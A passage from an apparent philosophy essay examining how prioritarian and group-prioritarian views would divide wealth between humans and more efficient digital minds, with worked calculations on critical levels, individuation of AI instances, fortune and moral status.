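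On the square-root curve with a critical level of zero, ten billion people at level 100 have a combined moral value of 100 billion. Someone at level 0.01 contributes 0.1, so a population of just over a trillion such people would be better, even though it would have only about 1% of the first population's total well-being. A utilitarian would consider the second population better only if it had more than a hundred trillion people.

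A positive critical level blocks this example, because lives at 0.01 then lower the score. It helps less with lives slightly above the critical level. At γ = 2 with a critical level of 1, twenty billion people at level 2 are better than ten billion at level 100, although they have 4% of the total well-being. How bad that sounds depends on how good a life at level 2 is. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) also show that many views thought to escape the Repugnant Conclusion still imply some instances of it. Earlier proofs relied on formal definitions that left out some repugnant cases.

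Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, makes this objection to critical levels in general. In the example, one person is at level 1,001, and adding a second at level 100 would not make things worse. A prioritarian would prefer both people to be at 500 instead. So two people at 500 are better than, or at least not worse than, the first person alone at 1,001. Yet the pair have less well-being in total, and each is worse off than the one person would have been. Raising the critical level above 100 doesn't help, because the same example works with larger numbers.

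An egalitarian could object that adding the second person creates inequality. Francis argues that prioritarians can't make this objection, since they care only about absolute levels of welfare and the second person's life is good. He thinks they must accept spreading welfare over more people or give up either transitivity or prioritarianism. He concedes that accepting the spreading is not clearly worse than other controversial positions about population, including the Repugnant Conclusion.

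Holtug once thought total utilitarianism more plausible than prioritarianism about population, but he later changed his mind, partly because a prioritarian gives more weight to avoiding a life at −50 than to creating one at +50. On the Kolm–Pollak curve with α = 0.02 and a critical level of zero, the bad life counts about 2.7 times as much. A utilitarian would approve a batch of new digital minds with slightly more than half at +50 and the rest at −50, but a prioritarian with this curve would reject any such batch with more than about 27% at −50. Holtug also thinks this makes the case for population growth weaker than it seems, because a very large population would probably include many lives not worth living.

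Holtug's defence depends on a curve that covers both good and bad lives, and prioritarians disagree about whether such a curve can work when the population varies. In *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, Brown (2007) argues that the simplest form of the view is untenable in such cases, though he thinks several revised forms are more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites his paper as a challenge to applying prioritarianism to both positive and negative levels of well-being. Atkinson curves can't cover both, because they are undefined for well-being below zero.

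### Confining priority to people who exist anyway

Parfit wanted to keep prioritarianism out of these disputes. He once proposed to "quarantine" choices that affect how many people exist, so that problems there would not count against the view elsewhere. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) restricted the view further. He held that prioritarian principles can't be applied where different people would exist in different outcomes, and wrote, "When we consider these cases, we need other principles."

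He defended the quarantine by analogy. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of infinite amounts of happiness and suffering, but we don't lose confidence in theories about finite amounts because of this. Francis replies that the analogy works only if every theory has the same trouble in the harder cases. Total utilitarians can extend their view to populations of different sizes without having to prefer less well-being spread over more people, so prioritarians' inability to do so still counts against their view.

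Another drawback of the restriction is that a planner who can create digital minds could seldom use prioritarianism, because nearly every way of spending the wealth affects which minds exist.

She might instead combine two principles, giving priority to individuals who exist in both outcomes and counting everyone else's well-being as a utilitarian does. Holtug shows that this mixture violates transitivity. His argument works, for example, with these numbers for a human and a digital mind.

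| Outcome | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 |
| B | 64 | 25 |
| C | 64 | 25 (a different mind) |

Let the priority curve be 20√w, so that the weight is 1 at level 100 and higher below it. The same two individuals exist in A and B, so both get priority, and B is better by 260 to 240. B and C are equally good, since each has the human at 64 and a digital mind at 25, though the digital minds are different individuals. Only the human exists in both A and C, so only she gets priority in that comparison. Her fall from 100 to 64 counts as a loss of 40, while the digital mind in C has only 21 more units than the one in A, so A is better. B is therefore better than A, and A is better than C, even though B and C are equally good.

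A simpler way to protect humans is to count only people who exist whatever the planner chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that prioritarians can limit their view this way, as utilitarians can. New digital minds then add nothing to an outcome's value, and if none exist yet, the planner spends all the wealth on the humans alive now. A prioritarian could instead count everyone who actually exists, now or later, but then her verdict depends on what she does. Happy digital minds would count only if she created them, so she would be right whether she created them or not.

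The protection lasts only as long as nobody creates digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that once super-beneficiaries exist, the complications about possible people no longer arise. The super-beneficiaries' claims then count in full, and the formulas for a fixed population apply. At γ = 2, a planner who started with no digital minds would give humans everything, but if a company had already created a million per human, she would give humans about 0.003%. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, has used the prospect of such claims as a reason not to create such beings.

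Future humans would lose their protection too. A child who might be born next century doesn't exist in every outcome, so she has no more claim on the planner than a digital mind that nobody has built. Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict view of this kind gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject it because of this.

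They suggest that a milder version that gives existing people some extra weight may appeal to more people. In the γ = 2 example, multiplying the weight of existing humans by 100 would raise each one's wealth only from about 1 unit to about 10, because her weight falls with the square of her well-being. To give each human 100 units, the planner would have to count her interests nearly 10,000 times as heavily as a new mind's, which is hard to reconcile with treating individuals impartially.

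## Should priority go to worse-off groups instead of individuals?

Instead of giving existing humans extra weight, Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, applies the priority curve to groups. He adds up the well-being of all humans and, separately, that of all digital minds, puts each total through the curve, and ranks outcomes by

g(W_h) + g(W_s),

where W_h is the humans' total well-being and W_s the digital minds'. A unit of well-being then matters more in the group with the lower total, whoever in that group receives it.

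Hong takes it as given that sacrificing all of humanity to utility monsters is wrong. He thinks rights or values other than well-being may count against it, but he asks whether someone who values only well-being and judges acts only by their consequences can also conclude that it is wrong.

### The calculation

Hong supposes that digital minds get 1,000 units of well-being from resources that would give humans one, and he uses the square-root curve. If humans get x per cent of the resources and digital minds get y per cent, the planner wants the largest possible value of

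√x + √(1,000 × y), with x + y = 100.

The algebra is the same as for one human and one digital mind, so the shares are too. Humans get about 0.1% of the resources, or 0.01% if digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient. Hong notes that 0.01% is also the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With a logarithm, each group gets half.

When priority goes to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals, the number of individuals in each group no longer matters, which is the purpose of the change. The next table assumes a million digital minds per human and a k of 1,000.

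| Steepness γ | Human share, priority to individuals | Human share, priority to groups | Each human's well-being relative to each digital mind's, priority to groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000001% | 0.1% | Equal |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50% | 1,000 times as high |
| 2 | 0.003% | 96.9% | About 31,600 times as high |

If priority goes to worse-off groups, creating more digital minds doesn't weaken humans' claim to wealth. Each new mind adds to its group's total well-being, which lowers the weight of any further gain to that group, so humans keep a percentage of all wealth as wealth grows.

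Giving priority to worse-off groups instead of individuals helps humans only if digital minds outnumber them. If eight billion humans shared the world with one giant digital mind, a square-root prioritarian who gave priority to individuals would leave that mind about one eight-millionth of the wealth, while one who gave priority to groups would leave it 99.9%.

On the square-root curve, group priority may not save even the last human. In Hong's replacement argument, a hundred humans are each replaced by ten digital minds, each a hundred times as happy as a human. If a human's well-being is 1, one remaining human and 990 digital minds score √1 + √99,000, or 315.6, while a thousand digital minds and no humans score √100,000, or 316.2, so replacing the last human is still an improvement. Keeping her becomes better only if there are resources for more than about 250 humans. With resources for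 eight billion, the best population includes about eight million humans. On a logarithmic curve, the best population would include fifty of the original hundred humans.

Adding up well-being within each group also removes priority for the worse off inside it, so a gain to a destitute human counts no more than an equal gain to a billionaire. Hong says that a prioritarian sum within groups would work too and that the choice makes little difference. But population sizes affect the division again if the planner takes the square root of each individual's well-being before adding up the group, then takes the square root of each group's total. With k at 1,000, humans get 9% of the wealth when the two populations are equal in size, 0.1% when there are a million digital minds per human, and 0.01% when there are a billion.

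### A job, some polar bears and reparations

Hong supports the view with three cases. In one, two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job that would benefit either of them by the same amount and nobody else. One belongs to a historically privileged group and the other to a historically marginalised one. Many people would think it better to hire the second applicant, although a utilitarian or an ordinary prioritarian would consider the two choices equally good. Hong argues that hiring the second applicant is better because it benefits a worse-off group.

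Redress for past wrongs or the value of a diverse workplace would explain the judgement equally well. Hong's formula can even favour the privileged applicant, because a group's total depends on its size. Suppose a privileged minority of one million people at level 50 has long dominated a majority of twenty million at level 10. The minority's total is 50 million and the majority's is 200 million, so the formula would give priority to the applicant from the minority.

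In the polar bear case, a planner can either set up a reserve where 100 bears would each have 5 units of well-being a year, or destroy their habitat to build a mall that would give 1,000 much better-off humans one extra unit each. The mall would produce 1,000 units and the reserve 500, yet wiping out the bears seems worse. Hong allows that ordinary prioritarianism might explain this, and it does on the square-root curve. If the mall raised each human from 100 units to 101, the humans' gains would have a total weighted value of about 50, compared with about 224 for the bears' lives.

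People may also care about the survival of the species rather than its total well-being. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025) defends an account of group well-being that fits this concern better than Hong's. On that account, a species' group well-being is what benefits its members taken together, including structures that support their welfare, such as reproduction and social organisation. A species could do badly in this sense even if its members' total well-being were large.

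The reparations case concerns two groups that are equally well off today, although one oppressed the other in the past. It may seem better to transfer some well-being to the group that suffered, even if total well-being stays the same. Group priority gives this result if it counts a group's past well-being. But it would recommend the same transfer if that group had been worse off because of centuries of bad harvests and nobody had wronged it. If the case for a transfer then seems much weaker, redress for past wrongs explains the original judgement better than group priority does. Redress would give no reason to favour humans, since digital minds have not oppressed them.

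### Which groups count?

Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a group of one, and something like total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to a single group. Between these extremes, the number of groups matters as much as the number of individuals does under ordinary prioritarianism. At γ = 1, every group gets an equal share, so if humans form one group, they get half the wealth when all digital minds form one group but 1% when digital minds form 99.

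Hong suggests that a group is morally relevant if belonging to it helps explain large differences in well-being. This criterion excludes groups based on surnames or hair count, and it separates humans from super-beneficiaries. It also seems to separate digital minds from one another. A mind ten times as efficient as a human is closer in efficiency to the human than to a mind a hundred thousand times as efficient.

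He treats the test as a guide, not a requirement. The Cantonese-speaking minority in China could count as a group even if its members were as well off as the majority, and humans could count as a group even if the digital minds around them had human-level lives.

A critic might propose counting everyone exactly as well off as Bob as a group. Membership trivially explains these people's level of well-being, and counting such groups would turn the view back into ordinary prioritarianism. Hong replies that nobody thinks a transfer to these people is better because they belong to Bob's group. He thinks we have to use such judgements to find out which groups matter, and he compares this with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different.

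For Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B is true in the worlds most similar to ours where A is true. Overall likeness is a poor measure of this similarity. If the president had pressed the nuclear launch button during the Korean War, a small malfunction would have kept the world much more like ours than an explosion would, but we don't conclude that the button would have malfunctioned. We use the counterfactuals we already accept to decide which similarities matter, and we can still learn about the logic of counterfactuals from the theory before anyone has defined similarity.

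The comparison with counterfactuals shows that Hong's view can be informative without defining a relevant group, but it helps less with the division between humans and digital minds. People agree about many ordinary counterfactuals and can use these to settle disputed ones. With humans and digital minds, the best evidence that humans are a separate group would be the judgement that they should keep some resources even though digital minds would gain more from them, but that judgement is itself in dispute. Someone who thinks that all conscious beings belong to one moral community could use the same method and end up a utilitarian.

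Some philosophers doubt that a group can matter apart from its members. Lyon, in *Can Social Groups Be Units of Normative Concern?*, argues that it can, because of causal properties that bear on the future. Humanity would more plausibly have such properties than the group of people who are exactly as well off as Bob. But this wouldn't show that a group with a low total deserves priority.

### Worlds that cannot be compared

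Another difficulty is that oppression can seem to improve the world by creating a new group. Suppose a single population has 1,000 units of well-being, and someone splits it into two groups by slightly oppressing its bald members, leaving them with 499 units in total and everyone else with 500. If each group's score is the square root of its total well-being, the combined score rises from 31.6 to 44.7.

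Hong calls this ridiculous. To avoid it, he adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations containing different groups are incomparable: neither is better, and they are not equally good. He admits that the principle has unsavoury consequences. Oppressing bald people no longer makes the world better, but it doesn't make the world worse either if it creates a new group.

A world with only humans is likewise incomparable with one that contains both humans and digital minds. Hong welcomes the implication that we have no reason to create digital minds for the sake of the well-being they would have. But the principle also implies that creating a group of digital minds that suffer terribly would not make the world worse, and that creating a group of happy ones would not make it better, even if every human gained too.

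The principle protects humans once digital minds exist. Hong distinguishes a future with only humans, one in which both groups live together, and one in which digital minds replace humans. He counts humanity as a group in all three because it already exists, even if it later dies out. The two futures with digital minds therefore contain the same groups, and living together can be better than replacement. Neither is comparable with the humans-only future, so if the only choice were between never creating digital minds and letting them replace humanity, the principle would give no reason to avoid replacement.

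It also fails to rank the outcomes if each human's replacements form a new group. Hong considers this problem moot, because society would have to treat each group completely differently for every new digital mind to belong to a new one. He may be dismissing the problem too quickly, since designers could build digital minds with very different capacities for well-being, and by his own test such differences can help to distinguish a group.

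A weaker principle would treat effects on existing groups as one consideration among several. It could condemn oppressing bald people because doing so lowers total well-being. But Hong rejects it because the enormous gain in total well-being might then outweigh the loss of humanity.

### Rich groups with poor members

A digital mind can be badly off even if digital minds as a group have an enormous total. If one human is at level 100 and a million digital minds are each at level 1, the group totals are 100 and one million. Applying a square-root curve to those totals gives a unit for the human a hundred times the weight of a unit for any digital mind. An ordinary prioritarian would apply the curve to individuals, which gives the digital mind's unit ten times the weight of the human's.

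If one of the digital minds were in agony at −89 and the others were at 1, Hong's view implies that raising it to 1 would do less good than raising the comfortable human from 100 to 101. This is hard to reconcile with most people's reason for being prioritarians. Hong's view also violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, since it implies that moving a unit from the human to any digital mind would make the outcome worse.

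Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can outweigh a large benefit to a worse-off one if the better-off individual belongs to a much more disadvantaged group. Otherwise, he argues, vast numbers of digital minds with slightly less well-being than the average human could crowd out human needs completely. This gives someone who wants to protect humanity a reason to accept the result, but it gives none to the suffering digital mind that misses out on the larger benefit.

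He is more worried by a case he calls "neglect the masses". The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. A planner can either double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or add one royal with an okay life. If the Masses are numerous enough to have the higher total and the curve is steep enough, adding the royal is better on this view.

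Increasing the number of people in the Masses can lead to their neglect only when γ is above 1. Suppose there are ten royals at level 100, a new royal would be at 10, and each person in the Masses is at 0.01. At γ = 2, adding the royal is better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the Masses once they number more than about five million. At γ = 1, the doubling adds about 0.69 to the score however many of them there are, while the new royal adds only 0.01. On the square-root curve (γ = 0.5), the doubling adds more as the Masses grow. Humans also get more than half of the wealth only when γ is above 1, if digital minds are the more efficient group.

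One of Hong's remedies is to replace each group's total with the Variable Value view, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka defended in 1982. On that view, total well-being matters most in a small population, but the average matters more as the population grows. The Masses would then count as badly off. However, for very large groups this is close to using averages, so group sizes matter again. With a million digital minds per human, a k of 1,000 and γ = 2, the human share would fall from 97% to about 3%, though at γ = 1 it would stay at half.

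Hong's other response is to accept the result. Humans are the Few compared with insects and the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries, so a rule that always favoured either side could leave humans with nothing. He considers his view a reasonable middle ground.

Parfit objected to judging populations by average well-being because the average includes people who died long ago. If the ancient Egyptians had been happy enough, having children today would lower the average and so would count as making the world worse. Hong sees a milder version of this problem in his own view. If Asim, an Egyptian, and Brandon, who is not Egyptian, are equally well off, whether it is better to give a chocolate bar to Asim or to Brandon may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

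Hong replies that his view never makes it bad to benefit either man or to let either group continue. He also regards sensitivity to history as an advantage because it supports reparations. But his view violates separability, the axiom that unaffected people have no bearing on a choice, because the lives of people now dead can determine who should get the chocolate.

Counting past well-being would also weaken humanity's claim, because humans have a long history and newly created digital minds don't. Hong's calculation of the human share leaves out past well-being. If past humans enjoyed as much well-being as 20 units of wealth would give humans now, a logarithmic planner with 100 units would give present and future humans 40 instead of 50. In an astronomically rich future, the difference would be negligible.

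### Later work

No published replies to Hong's paper seem to have appeared since 2024. The closest later work, Kim's *Aggregation, trade-offs, and uncertainties in AI wellbeing* (2025), compares several ways of weighing AI well-being against human well-being. Kim finds that our intuitions about familiar puzzles depend on whether the subject is a human or an AI, and suggests that species identity may itself matter morally. If it does, humans could have a special claim even when their group has the higher total, which Hong's formula cannot explain.

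Hendrycks offers a different way to keep the number of minds from always determining the outcome. His theory, Eigenism, weights well-being by connectedness to whoever is evaluating the outcome, and individuals who carry the same piece of information share the credit for it. If only one digital mind has a certain memory, making a thousand identical copies of that mind doesn't change the total credit for the memory. Copies count more separately as their histories diverge, and the planner doesn't have to decide where to draw the lines between groups.

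This protects humans less when they carry the same information as the copies. If one human and one digital mind share a memory, each gets half the credit. If the digital mind then becomes a thousand copies, the human's share falls to 1/1,001.

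## Are the digital minds really the better-off party?

Every calculation so far has assumed that we know how well off each party is. We took the digital mind's well-being to be its wealth multiplied by k, and whenever that was far enough above the human's, giving priority to the worse off favoured the human. But their ranking can reverse if we measure well-being over a different period, count individuals differently, or compare each being with others of its kind.

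### Long lives and short ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the priority curve to lifetime well-being. Suppose a good year of human life is worth one unit, so a person who lives 80 good years reaches level 80. A digital mind that has equally good experiences but runs a thousand times as fast passes her lifetime total in about 29 days. After a year it is at level 1,000, and at γ = 1 an extra unit for the human counts 12.5 times as much as an extra unit for the mind.

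Now suppose the firm running this mind starts a new copy and deletes it after an hour. At that speed, the copy experiences about six weeks in the hour, so its whole life comes to 0.114 units. At γ = 1, a unit for the copy then has about 700 times the weight of a unit for the human, and on the square-root curve it has 26 times the weight. The copy's life would be as good as the human's only if each of its moments were 700 times as good as hers.

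Shulman and Bostrom point out that the short-lived minds economic pressure could produce might be psychologically mature and able to live for a long time. They suggest that such minds could have an especially strong claim to life-extending resources if dying young is a great deprivation for someone who could have lived long, or very unfair when others do live long. The prioritarian formula makes this claim very strong. At γ = 1, giving the copy a second hour is as good as giving the human a second lifetime, because each doubles what its recipient has. On the square-root curve, the copy's second hour is as good as about two and a half more years for the human.

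A firm that ran one fast mind for a year would have a single individual at a well-being level of 1,000. If it deleted the mind every hour and started a fresh copy, it would have 8,760 individuals, each at 0.114. Both cases use the same hardware and produce the same total well-being, but humans are worse off than the single mind and far better off than the copies.

### Priority at a moment

A lifetime measure gives little weight to the present suffering of anyone whose past was very good. Suppose a digital mind that has already enjoyed 10,000 units of well-being is in agony today, while a human at 80 units has a headache. At γ = 1, each unit of relief counts only 1/125 as much for the mind as for the human, so the planner would treat the headache even if the agony were a hundred times as bad.

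A prioritarian could avoid this by applying the curve to how well off someone is at each moment and then adding up the moments. Relieving the agony would then take priority. The copy that lives for an hour would lose its special claim if the hour was pleasant, because having a short life doesn't make any moment of it worse.

But a planner who looks at moments must sometimes override what is best for a single individual. Suppose a mind will live for two years, and can spend both at level 16 or one at level 1 and the other at level 36. The uneven life has more well-being, 37 units against 32, and the choice affects nobody else. A square-root planner who looks at whole lives prefers the uneven life, but one who looks at moments prefers the even life, because 4 + 4 is more than 1 + 6.

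She also has to decide whether to measure moments by the clock or by the mind's own experience. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human has a thousand seconds of experience in each second of clock time. If its experiences are just as pleasant as the human's, it is a thousand times better off by the clock but no better off in subjective time. Subjective time seems the better measure. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience, in both quantity and quality. If so, slowing a mind down wouldn't change how its life feels, and it is hard to see why doing so should raise its priority.

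Looking at subjective moments instead of whole lives is also much worse for humans. Suppose each unit of wealth either raises a human's well-being by one level throughout their one remaining year or buys a digital mind another 1,000 subjective years at level 1. If neither has any earlier well-being to count, a square-root planner who looks at whole lives gives the human 0.1% of 100 units, as before. If she looks at subjective moments, she gives the human about 0.00000025%. She then counts each extra year for the digital mind in full, however many it has already had, so extending its life has the same effect as creating new minds.

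### One individual or a hundred

Whether deleting a copy ends a life is open to dispute. Bostrom and Shulman think that a digital mind's interest in survival can be satisfied when it moves from one computer to another. Suppose a firm copies a mind that has had a hundred good years, runs the copy for an hour and deletes it while the original carries on. We could say that somebody lived for only an hour, or that somebody with a hundred good years behind her lost the memory of an hour. The copy has an extremely strong claim to more life on the first description but a weak one on the second.

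The total also depends on how many individuals share the well-being. If the critical level is zero, one mind with 10,000 units of well-being contributes √10,000, or 100, to a square-root prioritarian's sum. Now suppose the same well-being is split evenly among 100 copies, each a separate individual. Each copy has 100 units and contributes 10, so together they contribute 1,000. No one is better off, but the moral value is ten times as great. In general, dividing a fixed amount of well-being equally among n individuals multiplies its value by n^γ when γ is below 1. For a utilitarian, γ is zero, so the division doesn't change the value.

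A positive critical level can reverse the effect. If the level is 200, the single mind adds about 86 to the score, while the hundred copies subtract about 414, because each copy falls short of the standard for a life worth adding.

Knowing how much experience there is doesn't help much in deciding whether the digital minds are better off. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one run. But they also say that the quantity can grow either with the number of subjects or with the number of times one subject has an experience, and two runs could be either.

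One argument for treating copies as a single individual is that we already treat a person that way over time. A woman of seventy may have little in common with the girl she was at seven, yet prioritarians add up the well-being of both before applying the priority weighting. Bostrom and Shulman point out that instances of an AI could be more closely related than distant stages of one human life, and suggest that they might share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation.

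Sharing well-being is harder to defend. If 99 copies are each at level 101 and one is at level 1, they have 10,000 units between them. At γ = 1, the unlucky copy has a priority weight of 1 if it counts as a separate individual, but only one ten-thousandth if it counts as part of one individual at level 10,000. Yet it feels none of the others' pleasure and won't remember it, whereas the woman of seventy can at least look back on a happy childhood.

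### A model, an instance or a conversation

If a system built on a large language model has any well-being, the individual that has it might be the model, meaning the trained network that every user shares. It might instead be an instance, which is one running copy of the network, or a single conversation, which has its own context and ends when the user leaves. The hardware doesn't settle which one it is, because one server can process many conversations at once, and successive replies in a single conversation may come from different machines.

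Suppose a model holds a million conversations, split evenly among a thousand instances, and each conversation contains 0.01 units of well-being. The table compares the results with a human who has 100 units.

| The individual is | Number of individuals | Well-being of each | Sum of square roots | Weight of a unit, compared with a human's, at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1/100 |
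| An instance | 1,000 | 10 | 3,162 | 10 |
| A conversation | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The total is 10,000 units in every row. If the model counts as the individual, it is a hundred times better off than the human. If each conversation counts as a separate individual, the human is ten thousand times better off than any of them. At γ = 1, a planner dividing wealth between this human and the AI system would give the human half, 0.1% or 0.0001% of the wealth, depending on which row is right.

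The company can also change how well-being is divided among individuals without changing anyone's experience much. If each conversation is an individual, ending each one halfway and starting another doubles the number of individuals and halves the well-being each one has. A prioritarian who counts this way would have to treat a limit on chat length as a decision about how long individuals live.

### Mice, humans and digital minds

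Even if we compare whole lives and agree on how to count individuals, someone could still object that a digital mind's level of well-being should not be compared directly with a human's. Philosophers have had much the same argument about animals.

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan rejects "unitarianism", his name for the view that people and animals have the same moral status, so that similar interests count equally whoever has them. *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett 2021) sets out Kagan's main argument. Human lives normally contain far more well-being than the lives of mice, because people have many goods that mice lack or have only in lesser forms. If some humans were as badly off as mice while others lived as we do, we would think the worse-off humans had a very strong claim to help. So if mice have the same moral status as us, we should give them priority over people,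 perhaps by leaving out expensive cheese for them, which Kagan thinks is absurd.

The reasoning that seems to give mice priority over humans also gives humans priority over digital minds. Anyone who rejects the first conclusion because mice have simpler minds has to explain why a digital mind couldn't dismiss our claims for the same reason.

A prioritarian need not accept that public money should be spent on cheese for mice. As Crummett notes, humans can gain much more than mice from the same effort, and unless priority to the worse off is absolute, a large benefit to someone better off can outweigh a tiny one to someone worse off. Suppose a mouse has a well-being level of 1 and a human has a level of 100, and the price of some cheese could give the mouse 0.001 units or the human one unit. At γ = 1, the mouse's gain counts 0.1 times as much as the human's, so the human should get the money.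 At γ = 2, it counts 10 times as much, so the mouse should get the cheese. The earlier comparison between a human and a digital mind used the same test, but here the human is the one who gains more from the same resources.

In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) also reject Kagan's charge that unitarianism demands too much of us. In their summary, Kagan claims that unitarianism would require humans to devote almost all their efforts to animals under any of four principles of distribution, including prioritarianism.

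Crummett adds that minds capable of greater flourishing are presumably also capable of greater suffering, so the worst-off humans may be worse off than the worst-off animals. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom allow that engineered minds might experience misery beyond anything a human can feel. If so, the individuals with the strongest claims in a mixed society could be digital, even if the average digital mind were far happier than the average human.

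These replies affect what we should do in practice, but they don't remove the judgement that bothers Kagan most, which is that an equal benefit would matter more if it went to a contented mouse than to a contented human.

### Humans and elves

Crummett uses the example of elves to argue that Kagan's objection fails whether or not we can trust our reactions to such cases. In fantasy stories, elves have roughly human minds but live many times as long. On Kagan's view, humans and elves would have roughly equal status, so humans should get strong priority because their lives are much shorter. Readers don't seem to agree. Stories such as *The Witcher* present a society's discrimination between humans and elves as something like racism.

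Crummett imagines an elven philosopher who argues that humans matter less than elves. If humans were their equals, she reasons, elves would have to favour them heavily because human lives are so short. She thinks elves obviously don't have to do this, so humans must have a lower status. Hardly anyone would accept her argument, though it has the same form as Kagan's argument about mice.

His explanation is that people tend to overlook natural inequalities. A difference in life expectancy between races seems unjust because racism causes it, while a similar difference between people with good and bad genes seems a matter of luck. If we are right to overlook natural differences, the difference between humans and mice is no objection to treating mice as equals. Otherwise, we shouldn't trust our sense that the mice have no claim.

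Digital minds don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Their long or ecstatic lives would be the result of someone's design, although humans' short lives are not. Crummett observes that the gap between elves and humans would seem objectionable if elves lived longer only because society had given them the resources to do so. A prioritarian doesn't need the distinction, because she gives priority to whoever has the lower level of wellbeing, whatever the cause.

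### Comparing each being with its own kind

Peter Vallentyne called the transfer of resources from humans to animals the "Problematic Conclusion" of egalitarianism. According to the blog post *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, he proposed to avoid it by distributing "fortune", which is well-being relative to a being's cognitive capacities, instead of well-being itself. A mouse with a good life for a mouse may be as fortunate as a human with a good life for a human. Holtug has written about how prioritarians should treat animals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia still describes extending prioritarianism to animals as a subject for future research.

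A being's fortune can be measured as its well-being divided by the typical level for beings with its capacities. If that level is 100 for humans and 100,000 for digital minds, a human at 100 and a digital mind at 100,000 both have a fortune of 1. A division of wealth based on fortune would therefore not treat the human as worse off. A digital mind at 50,000 would have a fortune of 0.5 and count as worse off than the human, although it has five hundred times the human's well-being.

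A prioritarian could include fortune in her formula in two ways. She could apply the priority curve to fortune itself, so that a thousand units of well-being for the digital mind add no more fortune than one unit for the human. Or she could still measure benefits in well-being and use fortune only to set their weights. The human shares below assume one human, one digital mind, 100 units of wealth and a k of 1,000.

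| Steepness γ | Ordinary well-being | Curve applied to fortune | Fortune sets only the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 50% | 3.1% |

In the middle version, the digital mind's greater efficiency and its greater capacity cancel out, so the two parties split the wealth evenly at any γ above zero. This lowers the human's share a lot at γ = 2 and raises it a lot at γ = ½. In the last version, the digital mind keeps the full benefit of its efficiency, and the human no longer gains from having less well-being. Even with an extremely steep curve, she gets no more than half.

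Fortune has serious drawbacks as a basis for priority. The blog post objects that the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities would count for less, because someone with limited capacities can be highly fortunate with very little. A threshold above which all rational agents had the same weight would prevent such differences among rational agents, but the post argues that nobody has found a non-arbitrary place to put one. The capacity for moral agency also comes in degrees. The post accepts the conclusion Vallentyne wanted to avoid, that we should transfer substantial resources to animals, even though it is demanding.

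Another difficulty concerns beings whose capacities can change. Suppose a human at level 60 takes an upgrade that brings her to 300 and raises the typical level for someone with her capacities from 100 to 1,000. Her fortune falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A planner who applied the curve to fortune would have to judge this a change for the worse, even though she has five times as much well-being and nobody else has lost anything. This violates one of the conditions that led to prioritarianism, which is that a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses.

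Developers would also have an incentive to exploit the measure by giving their digital minds an enormous capacity for happiness and leaving most of it unused, so that the minds count as deprived. Under the ordinary measure, unused capacity doesn't give anyone a claim to priority.

### Adjusting for moral status

Kagan keeps well-being as the measure but adjusts for status, which he thinks depends mainly on psychological capacities. In *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, a chapter of his book on animals, he holds that an animal has a weaker claim than a person at the same level of well-being because its status is lower. He also thinks a unit of well-being is worth less in itself when it belongs to a being of lower status. He admits that the details are uncertain and that the priority view, modified in this way, has problems.

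A small calculation shows how easily the adjustment can go wrong. Suppose a mouse has a tenth of a human's status, and the planner multiplies its well-being by 0.1 before applying the priority curve. If s is a being's status, the value of one more unit of its well-being is

s^(1−γ) × w^−γ.

When γ is above 1, lowering the status raises the value. At γ = 2, the mouse's claim becomes ten times stronger, because the planner treats it as even worse off than it is. To weaken its claim, she has to apply the curve before multiplying by status.

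Used in this second way, status can greatly reduce the human share of wealth. Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with higher status than ours, and finds the possibility humbling but not unacceptable. If the digital mind in the two-party case had ten times our status, the human share at γ = 2 would fall from 97% to 91%. If it had a thousand times our status, the share would fall to 50%.

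The effect might be smaller if status had only a few levels. Ordinary people differ in their capacities, so on Kagan's view they might also differ slightly in status. This mostly doesn't worry Kagan, but he expects it to worry many others. He answers them by suggesting that moral rules have to suit agents who have limited knowledge and find some rules too hard to follow. On this approach, a workable system would have perhaps half a dozen levels, with all normal adults on the same one. We might have to add a few more if we met superior beings. A digital mind somewhat cleverer than a human could then have the same status as a human, and only a much greater difference would give it higher status.

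A prioritarian who holds to the axioms described at the start can't accept either fortune or status, because both allow two individuals at the same level of well-being to have different claims. She can defend humans' claims against those of digital minds because humans are worse off, but she must then defend the claims of mice on the same ground, subject to how much mice can gain.

### Where is zero, and how long is the ruler?

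To say that one being has less than another, we need a scale that covers both. Theories of well-being can disagree even about which being is better off. A digital mind in constant ecstasy, with no friends and no knowledge of the world, is far better off than humans if well-being consists of pleasure, but might be worse off if it consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind has everything it wants, but it isn't clear that this makes it better off than a human with many projects, some of which fail.

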